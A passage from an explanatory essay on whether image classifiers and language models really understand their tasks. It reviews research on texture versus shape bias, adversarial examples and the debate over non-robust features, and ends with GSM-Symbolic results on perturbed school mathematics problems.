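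*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported such effects in programs that look for defects and other unusual images, although Kauffmann and colleagues describe their later study as the first to show them in unsupervised learning. Every program in the 2020 study was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, but those reasons differed between programs, and combining the programs reduced the problem. Combining networks did not work for Shah and colleagues, whose networks all relied on the same cue.

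## Do image classifiers rely on texture instead of shape?

Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on cues that fill more of an image. Texture, such as the pattern of fur or bark, is one such cue because it covers an object's whole surface. Two studies from the University of Tübingen challenged the usual view in the 2010s that convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, recognise objects by shape. These networks pass small filters across a picture. Researchers thought that the early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into a car.

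### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use an object's overall shape. These networks, called BagNets, examine a picture one small square patch at a time. Each patch gets a score for every possible label, and the score for the whole picture is the average over its *N* patches:

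score(label) = (1/*N*) · Σ score(label, patch *i*).

A BagNet averages the evidence from patches of an image, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect its output. An image of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

BagNets still did well on ImageNet. Using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, a BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five (out of 1,000) for 87.6% of the pictures, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The patches also showed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it up as a trophy.

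Small features are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but ordinary networks might still use shape. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures, keeping the local features but destroying their arrangement. The accuracy of VGG-16, a popular convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The researchers also covered patches of the pictures. When the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 of covering them together was nearly the sum of the effects of covering each one separately, as it is in a BagNet. Distant parts of the picture interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

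### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared networks with people. They first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have done worse just because the pictures looked unfamiliar.

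The researchers therefore made pictures in which shape and texture came from different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. When they repainted a picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top prediction was "Indian elephant".

The full set had 1,280 pictures from 16 categories. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. To score the results, Geirhos and colleagues ignored any answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture and calculated

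shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. It also made the network more robust to most of the distortions they tried, such as noise and low contrast, though not to blur. The preference for texture therefore came from the training images, not the network's design. This bears on the later question of whether robustness failures are gaps in training coverage. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on texture instead of learning shapes because texture is enough to predict the label.

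### Objections to the conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of this experiment:

- The textures also contain colours and small shapes. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used photographs of many copies side by side, so the "bottle" texture is a picture of rows of bottles.
- Style transfer repaints the background as well as the object. The texture then fills the whole picture, while the shape fills only part of it.
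- The icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

There is good evidence for the criticism about backgrounds. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested 86 networks on conflict pictures with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially, even though the shapes were unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues had seen something similar in a control experiment, where networks preferred texture less strongly when shown texture-filled silhouettes on a white background.

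It is harder to say how much the icons mattered. Geirhos and colleagues asked ten other people to ignore the shapes and choose by texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias, but they used the same icons. The bias may also have arisen because people could not tell what many of the textures were. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the conflict test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures.

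Kim and colleagues also object to the score because it ignores how often a network gives neither the shape answer nor the texture answer. A network that gives the shape answer for 8% of the pictures and the texture answer for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network with 80% and 20%, although the first network hardly recognises anything. This is a practical problem because convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often gave neither answer. When they could choose any of the 1,000 labels, they averaged 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers. When the researchers considered only a small set of candidate labels, the averages were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and pictures.

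### Preferring a cue and depending on it

Even a perfect conflict test would measure only which cue a network prefers. Burgert and colleagues argue that this preference differs from reliance, which is how much the network's accuracy depends on a cue.

Suppose a network gives 3 points to the object that matches the texture and 2 points to the object that matches the shape, then picks the object with the most points. When texture and shape match different objects, it always picks the one that matches the texture, so its shape bias is 0%. But if someone removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape still earns "cat" 2 points, so the network classifies the photograph correctly without any texture.

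To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a grid of 9 pieces and shuffling them, and used 36 pieces to disrupt local shape as well. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

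| | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted (9 pieces) | Local shape disrupted (36 pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 91% | 92% | 71% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93% | 94% | 73% |
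| CLIP (vision transformer trained with captions) | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training greatly reduced ResNet-50's dependence on local shape, but some other convolutional networks, including EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than 25% of their accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces.

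The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, because the filter changed the pictures much less than the shuffling did. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges wherever two pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a feature without fully removing it and can introduce such artefacts.

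The scoring also made the networks look somewhat worse, because an answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When the researchers accepted whichever category scored highest, the older ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy with 36 pieces, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, about the same as people.

The older ResNet-50 did depend on texture more than people did. It lost about 20% of its accuracy when half of the texture was removed, while people lost only 2%. So the study's title is too strong if "biased" means using texture more than people do.

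The two Tübingen studies and this one also conflict less than their titles suggest. Each of the 36 pieces is about 37 pixels wide, barely wider than a BagNet's 33-pixel patches, so shuffling the pieces would break up most of those patches. Shuffling 9 larger pieces would leave many more intact. A network that depended on features of about this size, wherever they appeared, should therefore do badly with 36 pieces and much better with 9, as the older ResNet-50 did.

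Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are much the same throughout, which includes rows of bottles. Burgert and colleagues use the word for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, so the outline of one small bottle would be local shape. The same network could therefore rely on texture under the first definition and on local shape under the second.

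Kim and colleagues tried to settle the question with pictures that show only a shape or only a texture, and found that ResNet-50 had almost no preference. Its texture score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures, in which shape and texture conflict. But the cues in the new pictures don't conflict, so the score measures how well the network recognises each cue by itself. The researchers also chose ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Different categories might have given a less even result.

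### How newer networks compare with people

Most recent image networks are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let each patch exchange information with all the others. This design makes it easier for a network to use an object's overall shape, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the table, the basic ViT did no better than ConvNeXtV2.

Doshi and colleagues tested the use of overall shape more directly with visual anagrams. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that can be arranged to form either of two animals, such as a wolf or an elephant. Because both pictures use the same pieces, a network that ignores their arrangement can't tell the pictures apart. A network scores a point only if it identifies both animals from a list of nine, which would happen by chance about once in 81 tries.

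BagNets scored 1–6% and ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 78%. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (76% and 75%), so ImageNet accuracy did not reflect this difference. The best networks came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

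Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches could exchange information in DINOv2, a transformer that was trained without labels and scored 61%. The score dropped sharply when each patch in the middle layers could use information only from nearby patches, but hardly changed when each could use information only from more distant ones. DINOv2's success therefore depended on combining information from distant parts of the picture.

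The anagrams also cast doubt on whether training on repainted pictures improves networks' use of shape. This training greatly raised their shape bias but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. A network's shape bias can rise only because it has become worse at using texture.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, using a different test in which large shapes are hidden in the layout of a scene. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures identified 14% of the shapes, and an ordinary one identified 9%. The researchers had more success when they imitated how human vision develops, starting training with blurred, greyish, low-contrast pictures and gradually making them clearer. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%, slightly above the average for children aged four to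 six. A version trained on ImageNet in this way identified 36% of the hidden shapes. Two much larger general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified 15% and 21%, though newer models have replaced both.

On the original conflict pictures, vision-language models have a shape bias between those of older networks and people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested models of GPT-4V's generation and found that most had a shape bias of 53–74%. They also changed one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by rewording only the question, without significantly affecting its accuracy. A preference measured with one question may therefore not hold for another.

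More recent results mostly suggest that models use shape more. Kim and colleagues found that both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, favoured shape on their cleaner pictures. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the recent transformers it covers use shape cues to separate objects from their backgrounds, and that randomising the textures did not affect several of them. It notes that stronger claims that these models resemble human vision would need direct comparisons with people. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language to the training of standard image networks shifted their answers from texture towards shape on a small set of pictures in which the two conflict.

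### From a failure to a rule

The elephant-skinned cat is good evidence that ResNet-50 did not classify pictures the way people do. The objections reduce the gap between 22% and 96% but don't remove it. The older ResNet-50 also did worse than people when Burgert and colleagues removed features one at a time.

The answer "elephant" doesn't show which rule the network used. It might have responded to the grain of the skin, to small shapes within the skin, or to both shape and texture with more weight on texture. As with the stars and moons, researchers can only tell these rules apart with tests where the rules lead to different answers, such as anagrams or pictures with one feature removed.

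The answer "elephant" may not even be a mistake. The robustness argument concerns changes that should not affect the right answer, but the people in the conflict experiment were told that no answer was wrong. Most people would say that shape should decide the label in ordinary photographs of animals. In satellite images, texture is often the right feature to use, since fields and residential areas differ mainly in their patterns. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied on texture much more than networks trained on everyday photographs, and the satellite-trained networks may have learned the intended rule.

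Networks rely on local features and whole shapes to varying degrees. When Burgert and colleagues cut images into 36 pieces and shuffled the pieces, the networks they compared kept between 22% and 76% of their accuracy. People kept about three quarters of theirs, so they use local features too.

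## Are adversarial examples mistakes, or responses to patterns people cannot see?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google made a network classify a yellow school bus as an ostrich in 2013 by changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Nobody doubts that the altered picture still shows a bus, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how to label a cat with elephant skin. Adversarial examples therefore look like especially clear evidence that networks don't understand what they classify.

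### How a tiny change can flip a decision

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the effect with simple arithmetic. A classifier could multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight, add up the results, and answer "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. In this example, a picture has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a photograph of a dog scores +5.

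An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.

The score falls from +5 to −5, and the classifier outputs "cat". In general, the score moves by *εmn*, where *ε* is the change to each pixel, *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of pixels. With enough pixels, even a change too small to see can flip the output.

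Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided whether to brighten or darken each pixel, the score would typically move by about 0.1 instead of 10. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a neural network behaves enough like a sum of its input pixels for the same attack to work. Their method calculates how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. In their best-known example, this changed a network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon". They also made larger, visible changes to handwritten digits that people could still read easily. One network misclassified 89.4% of these digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.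 Adding random noise during training hardly helped.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers fooled by adversarial examples "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade, because they work on natural images but unusual inputs expose them as fake. They did not think the problem was specific to deep learning, since simple linear classifiers have it too.

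The arithmetic is also compatible with a more favourable reading, because the weights may reflect real differences between dogs and cats. Suppose that pixels with positive weights are on average 0.005 brighter than mid-grey in photographs of dogs and 0.005 darker in photographs of cats, and that the reverse is true of pixels with negative weights. If we measure brightness from mid-grey, the average dog scores +5 and the average cat −5. Suppose too that each pixel varies independently around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A rule that used one pixel would then be right 50.8% of the time, but the weighted sum of all 10,000 would be right 97.7% of the time.

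In this case, the attacker's change of 0.01 per pixel is exactly the difference between the average dog image and the average cat image, so it replaces a faint pattern typical of dogs with one typical of cats. But if the weights had come from accidents in the training examples, the attack would work just as well even though the pattern would have nothing to do with the difference between dogs and cats.

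### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns that attacks exploit also help to classify natural images. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to average zero. If *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

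E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. The feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging small change *δ* to each image:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The faint pattern in the example with dogs and cats is non-robust because the attack reverses it.

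The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories such as dogs, frogs and ships. It went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a network in the ordinary way.
2. They chose a wrong category for each training picture and altered the picture very slightly until the network assigned it to that category.
3. They gave the picture the wrong category as its new label. A picture that people would call a dog might now have the label "frog".
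4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

In one version, they chose the wrong category at random for each picture. In the other, they used a fixed scheme in which, for example, every dog became a "frog". They repeated both versions with a restricted version of ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

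| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The lower figure, 43.7% for fixed labels, is more striking because a network that had learned from what people can see in those pictures would label ordinary dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. To score 43.7%, the new network must have learned the faint patterns that the attack had added, which must also occur in ordinary pictures of frogs.

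In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead removed such patterns from the training pictures. They used a network that had learned to resist attacks by training on attacked images. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until this robust network responded to both in the same way. The new pictures mainly preserved the features that the robust network used. Another network, trained on the new pictures in the ordinary way, was fairly accurate on ordinary pictures and also resisted attacks. So ordinary training doesn't always produce vulnerable networks, and the data must be part of the cause.

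Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar faint patterns. When the researchers trained five kinds of network on the pictures with fixed wrong labels, the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. On their view, the network's answer seems bizarre only because people can't see the evidence for it.

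### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the study in August 2019, and the researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Most of the commentators repeated or extended the experiments, and their results narrow the conclusions that the original experiments support.

The attack might have added faint traces of visible features along with the invisible ones. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a simple classifier restricted to ten features that small changes can't reverse. The classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures after training on the pictures with random labels. This is well above chance, so visible features explain part of the 63.3%. It scored only 6.8% after training on the pictures with fixed labels, so visible features don't explain the fixed-label result. Engstrom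 and colleagues reply that they had designed that version with this problem in mind.

Wrong labels can also carry information when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, ran it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on those pictures, labelled with the first network's wrong answers, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace also used a network that recognises handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained on these labelled pictures then recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concludes that the labels pass on what the first network has learned, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

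Engstrom and colleagues agree that one network passes something to the other, but argue that it must be useful features. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, another network trained on that label can learn that green suggests frogs. A network that learned only meaningless quirks from the first network's labels would do badly on ordinary pictures.

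Their best evidence for this reply came from another critic. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others of the same design. Nearly all of the resulting examples fooled the target network, but only 0.8% fooled a newly trained one, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment. After training on his examples, a network gave the correct answer for only 2.5% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, which showed that it had learned from what people can see. These labels also came from a trained network's answers, yet the new network learned nothing useful from them about ordinary pictures.

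Nakkiran had therefore found adversarial examples that are simply faults in one network. He also showed how such faults can arise. He trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could solve this task even if an attacker moved every pixel almost halfway from black to white. After one pass through the data, the network was robust too. By the end of training, it had memorised the wrong labels, and a change about ninety times smaller than the simple classifier could withstand flipped almost every answer.

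His repetition with the standard attack also complicates the original result, because it suggests that the kind of feature a network learns from such pictures depends partly on how the attacker alters them. When he limited how much any single pixel could change, the new network followed the visible content more often than the faint patterns (40.4% against 23.7%). When he limited the total change instead, it followed the faint patterns more often (33.2% against 27.3%).

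Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's faults will not remove them all. The evidence from both sides supports this claim, which is weaker than the study's title suggests.

A separate problem is that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature covers two different things, which Goh (2019) distinguishes in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. One is an "ensemble" of many weak, fragile cues that are useful together, like the 10,000 pixels in the earlier example. The other is a "containment", which mixes a good robust feature with a useless fragile one. A containment counts as useful and non-robust although its fragile part predicts nothing. The fixed-label experiment can distinguish the two, because an attack on a containment would change only the useless part, and a new network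 would link the good part to the wrong label and fail. Engstrom and colleagues agree that researchers need a better definition.

### Features, noise or artefacts

The *Distill* experiments show that some faint patterns predict labels in new pictures from the same collection. A hospital's metal token likewise predicts labels in new X-rays from the same hospitals. This predictive success doesn't settle whether a pattern reflects something about dogs or only how photographs of dogs end up in a dataset.

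Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that some of the patterns may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real features and random noise. Artefacts are regular effects of how an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed. Weather radar uses the same effect to measure how fast rain is moving.

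So an artefact can be both predictive and misleading. Another example occurs when engineers add smooth waves together to approximate a signal that has a sudden jump. The sum overshoots near the jump, and adding more waves never removes the overshoot. Engineers can reliably use the overshoot to locate the jump, but it gives them a wrong value for the signal's height. If a network's layers create similar patterns, those patterns could help it predict labels even though nothing in the animal corresponds to them.

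Buckner recommends identifying which networks and settings produce which patterns. A pattern that appears under very different methods is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another, which is some evidence that the patterns involved are not artefacts of a single method. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that examples made for a convolutional network can even fool a decision tree, which works by a series of yes/no tests. Transfer between similar networks is weaker evidence, since they may produce the same artefacts.

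### Why should human features be the standard?

Even if a pattern is real, people may feel that a classifier should not use it. Buckner connects this feeling to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours after *t*. Everyone expects green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

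Whether "grue" or "green" seems artificial depends on which words a person grew up with. Our definition of "grue" mentions a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before *t*, green after) could define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards", and "green" would seem artificial to them. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is entrenched in our practice, which might be a historical accident.

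W. V. Quine argued that we have some reason to trust the groupings that strike us as natural, because evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, and ancestors who noticed useful similarities were more likely to survive. But he also expected mature sciences to gradually replace this inborn sense of similarity with whatever categories gave the most successful theories.

Buckner suggests that networks may have started from different features than people do. Their non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, because people don't notice them, but Quine's argument doesn't show that science based on them would be bad. Networks had already predicted the folded shapes of proteins better than older models, and Buckner speculates that they might do so with patterns that people can't grasp. Birds with four kinds of colour receptor see real contrasts in plumage that most people miss.

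The argument is strongest where something other than human judgment determines the right answer. How a protein folds doesn't depend on what people think, so a network can predict the fold correctly from a pattern that seems strange to us. But the labels in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet name kinds of object that people distinguish, and the task is to apply those categories. If someone changes only the faint pattern in a picture of a dog, "frog" is the wrong answer because people would still see a dog.

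Training a network raises a version of Goodman's puzzle, because the training images that look like dogs to people are mostly the same ones that have the faint pattern typical of dog photographs. An adversarial example is an input that has only one of these two properties.

### Can people see the patterns?

People can see some of what fools networks. If they could not, it would suggest that people and networks recognise objects in very different ways. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled adversarial images. Many were abstract patterns that a network had confidently classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between the machine's label and a random alternative, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. Even with 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people picked the machine's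 label more often than chance would predict.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that the 88% is easy to misread. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who matched the machine on only two pictures counted as agreeing with it. They calculate that 45% of blindfolded people would have met this standard. Their table of average agreement, shortened here, shows more modest agreement.

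| Images in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Number of choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
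| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 60% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network also depended on which other labels they were offered. For an image of a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, since all of these can contain such a curve. With competing labels like these, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had been more than 99% confident with 999 alternatives. People seem to have used colour and rough shape to rule out labels, which they could do without seeing a volcano in the image.

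Zhou and Firestone make a useful distinction that still holds despite this criticism. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A standard classifier can't indicate the difference because it can only output one of its labels. Some of its strange labels may therefore be reasonable answers to the question "Which of these does the picture most resemble?"

Their images were mostly patterns or visible alterations, and they doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They add that this inability may have little to do with how people recognise animals. Some of these changes are too small for a screen to display, so they never reach the eye.

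Elsayed and colleagues tested whether altered photographs could mislead people who saw them only briefly. They altered the pictures to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. The changes were large enough to see but did not alter what the picture showed. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

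People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures where the same alteration had been turned upside down, which should have damaged the picture about as much. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people had to choose "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered to make the networks more likely to label it a dog. They chose the answer that the alteration favoured more often than chance would predict, so the alteration influenced which mistake they made.

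*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) points out weaknesses in this design. The alteration may have covered parts of the picture that people needed and that the upside-down version would have left clear. This could explain some of the effect, because people still made slightly more errors on the altered pictures (13.5% against 8.9%) when they had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs.

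In their own experiments, people could look at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, for instance, one version was altered to push networks towards "sheep" and the other towards "chair", and people were asked which looked more like a sheep. The photograph showed neither, so its content did not favour either answer. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people favoured the same version as the networks by about 3 to 7 percentage points. The smallest alterations changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255.

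So people are somewhat sensitive to these patterns, but a preference of a few points in a forced choice is very different from a model confidently calling an elephant a clock. Most people would normally ignore the alteration because they can recognize the object from the rest of the picture. The main difference between people and models seems to be how much weight they give to the faint pattern and to the visible object.

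The comparison also favours people, because attackers can calculate the most damaging change to a network from its parameters, but nobody can do this for a brain. All the images in these experiments were designed to fool machines, and some happened to affect people. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time may be more robust, or may have weaknesses that attacks on networks don't reveal.

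### Defences and newer explanations

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images with their correct labels. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. By 2019, according to Communications of the ACM, this was the most resilient defence, but it often made networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. Ilyas told the magazine that the drop in accuracy "is not necessarily a bad thing", since the lower score may better reflect how well a network recognises objects in the way people do.

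Veerabadran and colleagues noted in 2023 that larger networks with more training data had narrowed the gap with people on ordinary distortions, and that machines had become more robust than people to some kinds of noise. But as the linear example shows, resistance to random noise doesn't guarantee resistance to an attacker.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* lists several proposals besides linearity, including sharply curved boundaries between a network's categories. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Small changes to several features could then add up to a false signal for another feature that shares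 the same neurons.

If superposition is the main cause, many adversarial patterns are closer to Buckner's artefacts than to signs of a frog that people cannot see. This could still fit the evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks, if networks trained on similar data pack their features together in similar ways.

### What this means for understanding

The fixed-label experiment counts against the view that every adversarial example shows networks to be Potemkin villages, with no grasp of what they classify, because the patterns behind some of these examples help networks classify new pictures. Nakkiran's faults don't clearly support that view either. His network separated black from white robustly before it memorised the wrong labels, so a system can have this kind of fault and still have learned a rule that is mostly right.

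If the patterns are real features, the network grasps something, though not in the way people do. By Freeborn's definition, a network that uses them could have some understanding of a regularity in photographs, since it predicts new cases without having stored them. It would have less understanding of which animal a photograph shows, because its answer changes when the animal doesn't. The Doppler effect suggests a third possibility, that the network has learned a reliable pattern produced by its own processing or by the way people made the dataset, much as Clever Hans had learned to read the questioner.

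Even a system that recognises dogs might often fail this kind of test, because the attacker searches a vast number of possible changes for the worst one. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier of complex inputs, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on ordinary noisy inputs. If that is right, the mere existence of an adversarial example is weak evidence about understanding. The size of the change needed, and whether the same change would make a person hesitate, are more informative.

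## If a small change to a problem defeats a model, does the model lack the ability?

Attackers make adversarial examples by searching for the most damaging change to an input, but some models fail without such a search. In 2024, language models that solved over 90% of a set of school mathematics problems made many more mistakes when researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as one about the size of some kiwis. By the robustness argument, this should make us less confident that these models can do school mathematics. How much less confident we should be depends on what else could have caused the mistakes.

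### Mathematics problems with altered details

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template in 50 ways gave them 5,000 new problems with the same solution steps as the originals. In other versions, they added clauses that required extra steps, or a single clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models on the problems, giving each model eight worked examples first and letting it write out its reasoning.

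In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | One irrelevant clause |
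|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
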